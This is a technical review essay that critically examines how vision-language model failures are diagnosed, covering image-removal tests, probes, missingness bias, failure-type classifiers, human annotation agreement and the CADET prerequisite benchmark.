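The correction lowers the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.47. That is still high for models with no images, which supports the claim that these benchmarks are poor tests of vision. But the counts contradict another claim in the paper, that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was larger on both MedXpertQA-MM (39.9 points against 37.9) and MicroVQA (36.7 against 32.1).

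The result of removing the image also depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of one set of questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it.

Even a corrected ratio does not measure the share of answers for which a model ignored the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 858 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions right without images. Asadi and colleagues removed the 1,302 questions that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, then retested the models with images on the remaining 428. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2 per cent on these, compared with 68.0 per cent on the full set, so it must have got about 884 of the removed questions right with images.

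If the model had repeated the answers it gave without images, its 884 correct answers would include all 858 of its earlier successes, leaving only about 26 correct answers among the other 444 removed questions. That is 6 per cent, far below chance. Either the images or random sampling must therefore have changed some correct answers to wrong ones, since the models ran at a temperature of 1.

Luck also affects the cleaning procedure, B-Clean. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.75³). B-Clean removed 75 per cent of MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn that a high removal rate does not mean the removed questions don't need their images.

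Accuracy without an image also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as though an image were there. The extra instruction could also have made the model generally more cautious. In either case, a single "no image" score can't measure the model's language prior, because the score changes with the instruction.

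Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This shows that patterns in the text are enough to do well on that benchmark, but not that the multimodal models used those patterns when they had the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

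### Can a classifier find the answers that ignore the image?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of mirages in activations recorded while the image was present. To find examples of answers that did and did not rely on the image, they compared each reply with the model's reply to the same question without the image. They labelled the original reply "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty because it was missing or said it could not answer without it. They discarded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

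Both invented cone models would count as mirage-like if their wording stayed the same without the image, even though one of them had read the photograph. The opposite label means only that a model noticed the image was missing. A model may be good at noticing this and still answer from its prior whenever an image is present.

To stop a classifier from relying on the topic of the question, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. When some wordings led to a mirage-like reply and others did not, they paired one wording of each kind for the same image. They then trained probes on two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. On individual benchmarks, a linear probe of the residual stream labelled between 57 and 75 per cent of test cases correctly (chance is 50), while a classifier given only the text of the replies labelled between 45 and 67 per cent correctly. The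 probe's advantage was clear on VQA-RAD but very small for Ovis on MedXpertQA (68.0 against 66.7).

Another probe, trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97.4 per cent on VQA-RAD. This result does not establish that the probe detects whether the model used the image in the ordinary run, because the labels also depend on what the model does without the image. If the image-free activations cover the model's own reply, the probe may only be detecting a statement that there is no image. Even if they don't, they may indicate how the model is about to respond to the missing image.

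Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the "textual bias" regime, the model answers from the text and does not use visual representations. In the "spurious image" regime, it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. They think the second regime dominates on VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. GPT-5-mini judged that 98 per cent of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies could not be answered without the image, compared with 58 per cent for MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent for MedXpertQA.

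If a mixture of regimes made the probes less accurate on those two benchmarks, sorting the questions by whether they need an image should have helped. It did not, and accuracy stayed between 58 and 61 per cent. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that a question that needs an image for a person may not need one for a model. They therefore measure how much the question's text helps the model, using what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

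PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Mirage-like replies on VQA-RAD also tended to have lower values. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that the text of VQA-RAD questions contains too little information to answer them, which leaves spurious images as the explanation.

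But PHI uses only the probability of the correct answer, and a language prior can favour a wrong one. Suppose the cone question lowers the probability of the correct answer, "no", from 0.30 to 0.10. PHI is then log(0.10/0.30), or about −1.1, even if the error came entirely from the text. A low PHI is therefore compatible with either regime. Ben-Levi and colleagues write in the abstract that their results "expose two distinct regimes", but their conclusion describes the evidence more accurately, calling the division a hypothesis and saying that testing it will require interventions such as activation patching.

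### The effect of the image on one word

The log-probability gap that Zhao and colleagues used to predict hallucinated words comes from removing the image at every step of a longer answer. In their method, called SAFE, the gap for a candidate word w is

Δ(w) = log p(w | image features, prompt, earlier words) − log p(w | zeros, prompt, earlier words).

This score measures a causal effect, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as "diagnostic, not causal". It measures how much the log-probability of one next word changes when the model is given these image features instead of zeros, while the prompt and the earlier words stay fixed. It does not measure the image's whole influence on the answer, because the image also helped determine the earlier words.

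This matters for their finding that models rely less on the image as they write. Over 30 photographs, the average Δ on LLaVA fell from 0.39 in the first half of the answer to 0.07 in the second. With natural logarithms, the real features multiplied a word's probability by about 1.48 in the first half and 1.07 in the second. On another model, Shikra, Δ fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that visual grounding weakens as language priors accumulate. But suppose a model has written "A man throws a frisbee to his". The word "dog" is now likely even without the photograph, because it follows naturally from "frisbee", which came from the photograph. The score for "dog" would be low even though the image had shaped the whole sentence.

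The two runs also may not be fully separate. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues write that the runs share stored activations for the language part of the model, but elsewhere they mention such sharing as a possible future optimisation. If the stored activations for earlier words came from the run with the image, they would carry visual information into the run without it. The score would then shrink as the answer grew longer.

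A wrong word does not necessarily have a low score either. On 100 photographs, the average Δ was 0.211 for accurate object words and 0.185 for hallucinated ones. On average, the image features raised the probability of hallucinated words nearly as much as that of accurate ones, as one would expect if many hallucinations came from misread images. The similar averages also help explain why the score separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.574 here and 0.588 in the smaller test of 50 images.

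On InstructBLIP, the score is close to zero throughout, even though the model's captions mention about 70 per cent of the objects in the photographs. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the Q-Former, a module that extracts visual information with a fixed set of learned vectors. Zeroing the features may leave those vectors in place, in which case the run is not properly image-free. Whatever the exact reason, a score near zero can result from the way the image was removed, even when the image affects the model's words.

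### Blank, noisy, zeroed or absent

Each of these experiments needs a way to represent a missing image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that researchers usually cannot delete part of a picture. They have to replace it with something else, such as black pixels, and the model may respond to the replacement. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an image classifier that is given photographs masked with a grid of squares, which looks rather like a crossword. The classifier labels them "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle" regardless of which regions the mask covers.

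This distortion is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) explains that altered inputs often fall outside the range the model was trained on, which can push its predictions in a particular direction. One way to measure the bias is to remove features at random from many inputs and check whether the overall distribution of predictions shifts away from what a neutral model would produce.

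Multimodal models allow even more substitutes for a missing input. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tests zeros, repeated whitespace tokens, random vectors, and all-black or all-white images. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) shows that the choice of substitute can matter a great deal for words whose use depends on a speaker's viewpoint.

| Model | Accuracy with no image | With an empty image | With an unrelated image |
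|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o did best with no image and worst with an unrelated one, while Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite order. An unrelated photograph is a familiar kind of input, but it may support a wrong answer. Ovis2-8B's accuracy of exactly zero suggests that it stopped giving usable answers when the image lacked the relevant content.

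In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence when they offered models the option "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 1 per cent of normal photographs and never chose it in the condition labelled "no image". It chose it for 5 per cent of photographs with three quarters of their area blacked out, and for 81 per cent when the image was mostly random noise. Whether this model appears to recognise that it can't see therefore depends on how the image is removed or obscured.

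A blank image can also carry meaning. In another experiment by de Curtò and colleagues, Gemma 4 chose the speed and direction of a simulated rover. It ordered a stop on 81.6 per cent of steps with the camera image and on all 5,000 steps with a blank one. Stopping is sensible when a camera shows nothing, so the test may have shown how the model handles a failed camera rather than what it does by default.

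Two checks from the same study help to avoid false conclusions. The first is to count changed decisions separately from unusable replies. One model's output depended strongly on whether the image was blank, but only because 54 of its 144 replies to blank images were unreadable, against 1 of 144 for real ones. Its readable decisions showed no dependence on whether the image was blank. The second check is to send the same image twice. One model changed its decision on 77 per cent of frames when the image was blank, but also on 79 per cent when the image stayed the same, so the 77 per cent is not evidence that it used the image.

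Zhao and colleagues compared four substitutes for the visual features in SAFE by scoring the quality of the resulting answers on a hallucination benchmark. Zeros scored 3.55, a vector trained to represent "no visual input" scored 3.48, shuffled features scored 3.22, and random noise scored 3.15. They argue from this that zeros are not uniquely abnormal. The comparison supports zeros as a practical choice for reducing hallucinations, but it doesn't show that zeros and the trained vector give similar values of Δ for individual words, which matters if Δ is supposed to measure reliance on the image.

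### When the answer stays and the activations move

A model's answer can stay the same while its confidence changes. Lan and colleagues blacked out the object named in a POPE question. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" for 99 per cent of the original photographs and 94 per cent of the masked ones. Across the models, the margin between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank but remained well above its level without an image. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is the same, but the margin drops from about 2.9 to 0.4. The models were using the object's pixels, but the rest of the scene or the outline of the mask was often enough to keep the answer at "yes".

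In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's final-layer activations moved when they shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated an image, or added text such as "Answer is X". They compared this movement with the average distance between the activations for unrelated images. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the geometric changes moved the activations by 4 to 9 per cent of that distance. The added text moved them by 78 per cent but changed only 19.2 per cent of the answers.

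The 78 per cent figure comes from activations averaged over a freely written answer, so it partly reflects changes in wording. It also appears to include the cases in which the answer changed. Activations at the last token before the answer begins give a cleaner measurement. There, the added text reduced the average cosine similarity to the original activations to 0.866. If the activations had moved only when the answer changed, the average similarity in those cases would have to be about 0.30. That seems unlikely, so the activations probably also moved in many cases where the answer stayed the same.

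This is good evidence that a model's activations can change even when its answer does not. It does not show that the model used whatever changed, because activations can change in ways that do not affect the output. Wani and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than mechanistic, and they did not trace the changes to particular components.

Wani and colleagues also report a case in which removing the image is more informative. On the hardest POPE questions, the model almost always answered "no" when the image was blank. When it had wrongly answered "yes" about a photograph, mildly altering the photograph pushed it back towards "no". They conclude that these errors came from fragile visual features and not from a language bias towards "yes". We can't determine the language prior from the blank-image answers, since "no" is correct when there is nothing to see. But the false "yes"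 generally appeared with the photograph and not with the blank image, so something in the photograph must have helped to produce it.

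## Predicting the type of failure

The V, L and A scores can be useful even if they don't each track a single cause. If spatial errors tend to come with one combination of scores and object errors with another, a classifier can learn those combinations and predict the type of a new error. Prakash and colleagues trained such classifiers and offer them as their main evidence that the scores can be used to diagnose failures. The accuracy they report is very high, but most of it comes from recognising which kind of question the model was asked.

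### How the classifier learns its labels

Each of the 58,440 outputs becomes a row containing its scores and a label, such as "object hallucination" or "spatial". In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the rows into five parts with the same mix of labels, fit the classifier on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. Prakash and colleagues used logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM as classifiers. Logistic regression adds up weighted scores. XGBoost and LightGBM build a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, so they can learn rules such as "high A, but only when V is low".

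The published AUROC measures how well the classifier separates each label from all the others, averaged across labels with more weight on common ones. XGBoost reached 0.78 from confidence alone, 0.95 from V, L and A, and 0.97 from all four numbers. Logistic regression reached 0.75, 0.83 and 0.87 with the same inputs.

According to the description of the experiment, correct answers get the label "no failure" and only mistakes get a failure family. But in the published counts for the pooled test, 86.5 per cent of the 38,364 outputs labelled "object hallucination" are correct answers. A correct answer that there is no dog in a POPE photograph therefore counts as an object hallucination. The label "none" covers answers to the answerable VizWiz questions, and more than half of those answers are wrong.

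Each label is a property of the question, and the dataset nearly determines it. Every POPE question has the object label and every VSR question has the spatial one. Always guessing a dataset's most common label would be correct for 88 per cent of outputs. In the paper's own control, dataset identity alone reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than the 0.954 from V, L and A.

The macro-F1 score confirms this reading. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of cases assigned the label that actually have it) and recall (the share of cases with the label that are assigned it). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Applying the most-common-label rule to the published counts gives a macro-F1 of 0.558, the same figure reported for dataset identity.

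### What the controls leave

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that failure families and datasets overlap, and report several controls. Adding V, L and A to a classifier that already had the dataset, model and confidence raised AUROC by 0.005, to 0.991, and macro-F1 by 0.078, to about 0.78. Since the dataset fixes the label for all POPE and VSR questions, this gain can only come from distinguishing two kinds of question within HallusionBench and two within VizWiz.

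A stricter version labels correct answers "no failure", and there the scores raised AUROC from 0.847 to 0.853 and macro-F1 from 0.308 to 0.348. This is a small gain from a low base, and even these labels are doubtful. The published macro-F1 for dataset identity is 0.145, which is what always answering "no failure" would give with six labels; with five, it would give 0.174. The sixth label is probably for wrong answers to answerable VizWiz questions, which have no failure family in the pooled data. By the published accuracies, these make up about 6,350 of roughly 13,700 errors, so nearly half of the mistakes would have no type to diagnose.

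The controls within each dataset look more promising. They all include the identity of the model.

| Dataset | What the classifier has to separate | AUROC from confidence | From V, L and A | From all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Attribute questions from object questions | 0.634 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| VizWiz | Unanswerable questions from answerable ones | 0.707 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| POPE | Wrong answers from correct ones | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
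| VSR | Wrong answers from correct ones | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.735 |

POPE and VSR each have only one error label, so "diagnosis" within them just means detecting errors. On VizWiz, the label records whether people could answer the question from the photograph, regardless of what the model said. The models had instructions to reply "unanswerable" when they couldn't tell, and they did so on 77.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Reading the reply might therefore work about as well as computing three scores, but the published comparison includes only confidence.

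HallusionBench comes closest to a test of failure types, because it has two error labels. But the test covers all 3,804 outputs, of which about 61 per cent are correct. None of the four controls tests whether a classifier, given two wrong answers, can identify the type of error in each. The roughly 1,500 wrong answers on HallusionBench would be enough to try this.

When Prakash and colleagues held out one model at a time, the scores improved macro-F1 from 0.558 to 0.716. This is encouraging for use on new models, but it is weaker evidence about new questions because all four models answered the same ones. Unless the researchers also held out questions, the classifier had already seen each test question with the same label and another model's scores.

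The other control trains the classifier to detect wrong answers on three datasets and tests it on the fourth. Every published AUROC is below 0.5. For confidence, the AUROCs are 0.20 on POPE, 0.29 on VSR, 0.30 on VizWiz and 0.34 on HallusionBench. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.80, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.66, which is about how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers within each dataset, so the calculation may have swapped the two outcomes. If so, V, L and A transfer worse than confidence to all four datasets, with corrected AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.67. If the published figures are right, the classifier tends to rank wrong answers as safer than correct ones on every new dataset. Prakash and colleagues call these results weak and treat them as a stress test.

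The strength of the image degradations made almost no difference. On a subset of 10,540 outputs, AUROC was 0.785 with weak degradations, 0.786 with the standard ones and 0.783 with strong ones, compared with 0.632 for confidence. Leaving out any one of the four degradations also changed little, so the classifier's performance evidently doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. But a classifier that recognises kinds of question would be just as stable, so this robustness can't show that the labels describe failures.

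### Why the most important feature is not the source

In the pooled XGBoost classifier, A has a feature importance of 0.50, L has 0.20, and V and confidence have 0.15 each. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that A is the most useful score for separating failure families. A's high importance does not mean that most errors come from faulty links between image and text.

Feature importance measures how much a classifier relies on each input. The classifier may rely on A because A differs between datasets. For each of the four models, A is much higher on VizWiz (averages of 0.48 to 0.64) than on POPE (0.06 to 0.34). One likely reason is that the short free answers on VizWiz change more easily. A tree that splits on whether A is above 0.4 will often identify the dataset, and therefore the label, without any information about what caused an error. LLaVA-Mistral has the largest relative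 gap (0.48 against 0.06), and its XGBoost classifier also has the highest importance for A (0.69).

The ranking also depends on the algorithm. LightGBM gives A 0.36, confidence 0.27, V 0.22 and L 0.15, so L drops from second place to last. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate, so there is no reason to prefer one ranking over the other. When two scores contain much the same information, trees can use either, so how much importance each score gets is partly arbitrary.

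### Can one confidence value identify the type?

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, all with a confidence of 0.90. Sixty are object errors and forty are spatial. A rule that sees only the confidence has to give all of them the same label. Its best choice is "object", and it will be wrong forty times. In general, the lowest possible error rate at confidence c is

1 − max P(type | c),

where the maximum is the share of the most common type at that confidence. The first proposition in HalluPrism generalises this example, with "no failure" as one of the types.

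But the argument doesn't depend on confidence being a single number. If sixty object errors and forty spatial errors all had V = 0.23, L = 0.90 and A = 0.64, a rule based on the three scores would also fail forty times. And one number would be enough if confidence were always below 0.7 for spatial errors and above 0.7 for object errors. The proposition therefore can't show whether three scores identify types better than one, which has to be tested by experiment.

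### Better typing need not mean better abstention

An abstaining system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, it needs to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, which is a different task from sorting the wrong answers by type.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.90, of which 80 are correct. A is high for half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. The wrong answers with high A are all spatial errors, and those with low A are all object errors. A then identifies the type of every mistake, but it doesn't help the system decide when to abstain, because 20 per cent of the answers are wrong whether A is high or low. Prakash and colleagues prove that such cases can exist.

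They also tested three formulas that lower the confidence when V, L or A is high. The first multiplies the confidence by 1 − max(V, L, A), the second by 1 − 0.3V − 0.3L − 0.4A, and the third by the geometric mean of 1 − V, 1 − L and 1 − A. Plain confidence was better than all three at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with a pooled AUROC of 0.783 against 0.638, 0.767 and 0.640 respectively. Even when the best formula was chosen separately for each of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, it beat plain confidence in only one.

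The failure of the first formula was predictable. Since L is almost always the largest score, the formula is nearly always c × (1 − L). Below its cap, L equals c_blank / c, so the product simplifies:

c × (1 − c_blank / c) = c − c_blank.

The formula only measures how far confidence falls when the image is removed. Suppose a model answers "yes" at 0.95 with the photograph and "no" at 0.95 without it. The photograph reversed the answer, but the formula gives a score of zero. An answer whose confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.50 scores 0.10, so the system would rank it as more reliable. If a system answered only the 5 per cent of questions with the highest scores, it would be wrong on 29 per cent of them using this formula, compared with 1.8 per cent using plain confidence and 23.4 per cent if it answered every question.

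Prakash and colleagues say that learned combinations of the scores might do better and leave them for future work. The POPE control in the table above already tests this, because abstention requires separating wrong answers from correct ones. Adding V, L and A to confidence raised AUROC from 0.823 to 0.860 on POPE and from 0.722 to 0.735 on VSR. So the scores seem to contain some extra information about correctness, at least on POPE, and the hand-written formulas made poor use of it.

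### What human labels can validate

To see whether people would recognise the sources of failure that the scores are supposed to reflect, Prakash and colleagues asked three undergraduates to label 200 outputs, 50 from each dataset. The options were weak visual evidence, reliance on a language prior, alignment error, mixed, unclear and no failure. The annotators saw the image, the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and whether it was correct, but not the scores.

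Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the six labels, kappa was 0.236. All three annotators agreed on 20.5 per cent of the outputs and exactly two agreed on 61.5 per cent, so a random pair agreed 41 per cent of the time. The rate expected by chance, inferred from the published kappa, is about 23 per cent. On VizWiz, kappa was only 0.086.

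The paper also reports "raw agreement" of 82 per cent, but this is the share of outputs on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same label. Three people picking at random from six labels would reach 44 per cent.

Kappa rose to 0.48 when Prakash and colleagues merged the labels into two groups, those that name one of the three sources and those that don't. This higher agreement may largely reflect the correctness flag, since 106 of the 140 wrong answers have a named source in the final labels, compared with 1 of the 60 correct answers. Annotators who mostly followed the flag would agree quite well on this distinction. The instructions probably also lowered the six-label kappa, because they gave two labels, "unclear" and "no failure", for a correct answer with no visible problem.

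After the researchers resolved the disagreements, 107 outputs had a clear source, and 71 of those were alignment errors. The dominant score, rescaled for each model and dataset, matched the human label in 39 cases, or 36 per cent. Always answering "alignment" would have matched 66 per cent. A small classifier trained on V, L and A reached an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for confidence. The paper presents this as limited support for the scores. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the three sources, was 0.33, the same as guessing.

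Perfect agreement among the annotators would show that people apply the categories consistently to what they see, which is worth knowing, but it would not show that the categories match causes inside the model. The annotators could see both the cone and the car clearly and could tell that the model had the sides wrong, and their instructions were to call this an alignment error. A model that ignored the photograph and guessed "yes" would receive the same label.

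Prakash and colleagues accept this and say the audit is not ground truth. They add that low agreement between the scores and the human labels would still be consistent with their claim that the sources are entangled. Because the claim fits both high and low agreement, the audit provides little support for it.

### Sorting thousands of errors by cause

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply similar labelling on a much larger scale in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Their benchmark has 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why a man stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The researchers sorted 8,573 failed attempts into eleven causes. They attribute 53 per cent of failures to perception, 41 per cent to "latent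 inference" about things not shown, and 5 per cent to reasoning.

This split depends heavily on how one category is classified. The most common cause, at 21 per cent, is missing a decisive visual cue, which is counted as latent inference. Failing to notice something visible could just as well count as perception. Reclassifying it would raise perception from 53 to about 74 per cent and lower latent inference from 41 to about 20 per cent.

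The categories also describe what the model got wrong, so they are closer to failure families than to sources. Guo and colleagues define perception errors as errors about properties visible in the image. Such an error could occur because the vision encoder lost the relevant detail or because the language model didn't use it.

On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. Guo and colleagues infer that failures are systematic across models, but part of the consistency may come from the questions. If a question asks whether a car fits into a gap, a wrong answer will almost inevitably look like an error about size. Size and fit account for 62 per cent of failures on questions about whether an action is physically feasible, and for 56 per cent on questions about reaching a place.

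Better evidence for the labels comes from an experiment in which models could use tools to inspect the images again. Across four combinations of model and software, failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110 and errors about size from 137 to 105, while errors from mistaking overlap in a flat picture for real alignment in depth barely changed (102 to 101). One would expect this pattern if the labels were roughly right, since zooming in can reveal a small detail but can't add depth to a photograph. However, the two tests also differed in other ways. Claude Opus 5, for example, used about 44,000 thinking tokens per question with the tools and about 2,900 in the ordinary test.

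### What agreement between model judges covers

Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers in this benchmark. To check its grades, Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade five models' answers. Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95 per cent of 2,620 answers, with a kappa of at least 0.92. Claude Opus 5 did not favour its own answers.

That is far higher than the agreement among the human annotators in HalluPrism, but the tasks are very different. The judges compared a written answer with a reference answer and a list of required points, without seeing the image. Their agreement makes the accuracy figures more trustworthy, but it doesn't validate the eleven causes, because the judges in this check decided whether an answer was correct, not why it was wrong. Even judges who agreed about causes could share misleading assumptions.

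### Labels built from tests of the model

A label can instead record how the model behaves in follow-up tests. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, built such labels for questions that require a model to recognise something and then recall a fact about it, such as where the moth in a photograph is native to. They first removed every question that any of their four models could answer when shown a blank white image. They then put the remaining 6,979 questions through a series of checks, separately for each model.

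1. The model must recognise the subject. It has to say "yes" when asked whether this is, for example, a pale tussock moth, and "no" to three other names of the same general kind. Random answers would pass this check about 6 per cent of the time, and always saying "yes" would fail. If the model doesn't pass, the label is "unknown entity".
2. If the model recognises the subject and answers the original question correctly, the label is "success".
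3. If it recognises the subject but answers incorrectly, the researchers ask again and name the subject in the question. A correct answer now gives the label "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one gives "unknown fact".

For another label, "visual-evidence failure", the researchers took images of subjects that the model recognised and added blur, noise and other degradation in steps until the model no longer recognised them.

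These labels improve on the benchmark categories in HalluPrism because they separate correct answers from failures and can differ between two models that fail the same question. "Unknown fact" was usually the most common outcome, at 51 to 64 per cent of questions about plants and animals and roughly 37 per cent of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

These labels still describe only test results. A model may reject three randomly chosen mammals without identifying the exact species, and then fail the factual question because it didn't recognise the animal precisely enough. The failure would be labelled "unknown fact" if the model also failed when given the name, or "unrecallable fact" if the name supplied the missing detail and the model answered correctly. Vo and colleagues discuss this problem and say their labels should not be read as causal ground truth.

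They then trained probes to predict each decision from the model's activations before it began to answer. They measured success by PR-AUC, which summarises the share of flagged cases that are correct as the probe flags more cases. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases, so the baseline varies by task.

The strongest result was in separating visual-evidence failures from unknown entities, with a PR-AUC of 0.970 against 0.314 for random guessing. But all the images in the first group had been artificially damaged, while those in the second were originals. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting blur or noise, without any information about why recognition failed. Adding the same damage to the photographs of unknown entities would be a simple test of this. Vo and colleagues also warn that the result does not extend to naturally poor photographs.

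Predicting whether the model would answer correctly after recognising the subject was harder, but the best probe scored 0.627 against a baseline of 0.296. The best probe for distinguishing unknown facts from unrecallable ones scored 0.535 against a stated baseline of 0.498. Vo and colleagues describe this as a weak but useful signal.

That baseline is hard to reconcile with the other results. A probe of the image tokens scored 0.332 on the same task, which would be far worse than guessing. The published shares suggest that unrecallable facts make up 17 to 36 per cent of these cases, so random guessing should score in that range if they are the positive class. The best probe would then be clearly better than chance, and the image-token probe would be close to chance. Without the exact mix of labels in the test set, it isn't possible to say how well the activations distinguish a fact the model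 lacks from one it fails to retrieve.

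## Supplying correct or incorrect intermediate answers

Vo and colleagues told the model the subject of a photograph, then repeated their question to see whether it could answer. Researchers can supply other intermediate answers in the same way, such as the positions of the traffic cone and the car.

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) apply this test to tasks with several steps. Their benchmark, CADET, appeared in September 2026 and comes from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Stanford University. They want to find out whether a model gives a wrong answer because it is bad at the final step or because it failed at an earlier step that the final step depends on.

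### A task as a graph of smaller questions

CADET splits its 10 tasks into 46 "unit tasks" with more than 33,000 questions. One task shows several images of a traffic scene and asks the model to put them in chronological order. This task has five prerequisites: locating the objects, estimating the camera's viewpoint, comparing distances, detecting motion and identifying interactions. An arrow in the task's graph means that CADET's designers think one step needs the result of another.

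For each prerequisite, the researchers can insert a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. They insert answers as text, along with the corresponding question. Correct answers about locations also come with a box or path drawn on the image.

A model's natural capability on a step is its accuracy when no prerequisite answers are supplied. Its intrinsic capability is its accuracy when given correct answers to all the prerequisites, and its resilience capability is its accuracy when given wrong answers to all of them. When intrinsic capability is higher than natural capability, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that cascade from earlier steps. They attribute the errors that remain when correct answers are supplied to a deficit in the step itself.

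Two further scores describe how much each prerequisite matters for the final answer. The sufficiency score, S, is the share of failures that disappear when the model receives only that prerequisite:

S = (accuracy with only this answer − accuracy with none) / (1 − accuracy with none).

In the published example, accuracy at ordering the images is 0.27 with no help and 0.65 when the model is told the viewpoint. S is therefore 0.38/0.73, or about 0.52.

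The necessity score, N, is the share of successes that disappear when the model receives every prerequisite except that one:

N = (accuracy with all answers − accuracy with all but this one) / accuracy with all answers.

If accuracy were 0.80 with all five answers and 0.60 without the viewpoint, N would be 0.25. Negative values of either score count as zero. The same formulas can compare a correct answer with a wrong one, or a wrong one with none.

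A prerequisite can have a high S and a low N. In a task about counting musical notes, the three prerequisites each had an average S between 0.51 and 0.59 but an N between 0.04 and 0.16. Supplying the correct answer to any one of them rescued more than half of the failures, but withholding it made little difference when the other two were supplied. Only removing answers one at a time would have made all three seem unimportant, which is the problem of redundant causes that Mueller described. The three values of S also add up to more than 1.5, so some failures must be rescuable by more than one prerequisite, and the scores can't be read as the share of failures that each prerequisite caused.

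### What the 12 models did

Hu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The table shows average accuracy on the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites.

| Type of step | No answers inserted | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

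Without help, models did worst on cognitive steps, such as counting, arithmetic and explaining causes. Supplying correct answers to the prerequisite steps removed just over half of these errors and made cognitive steps the second strongest category. Hu and colleagues conclude that deficits are more persistent in spatial and temporal steps, where 72 to 75 per cent of the errors remained.

Supplying only the prerequisite with the highest S gave 84 per cent of the gain from supplying all of them. This was often not the prerequisite on which the model did worst. In the image-ordering example, the model did worst on identifying interactions, but being told the viewpoint helped it most. On the tasks with the most prerequisites (5.25 on average), supplying the prerequisite with the highest S gave 76 per cent of the full gain, while supplying the one with the lowest accuracy gave 36 per cent.

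That comparison could hardly have had a different result, because the denominator of S is the same for every prerequisite of a task, so the prerequisite with the highest S is the one that raised accuracy most. If the researchers also chose the step and measured the gain on the same instances, chance will have inflated the 84 per cent somewhat, since these tasks have only 79 to 154 instances each. The result still shows that a model's weakest step is often a poor guide to which answer would help it.

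### What the bounds establish

Hu and colleagues prove that S and N are lower bounds on two quantities from causal inference, the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a failed case would have succeeded if the researchers had supplied the answer. The probability of necessity is the chance that a successful case would have failed without it. The proofs adapt earlier work by Judea Pearl and Jin Tian.

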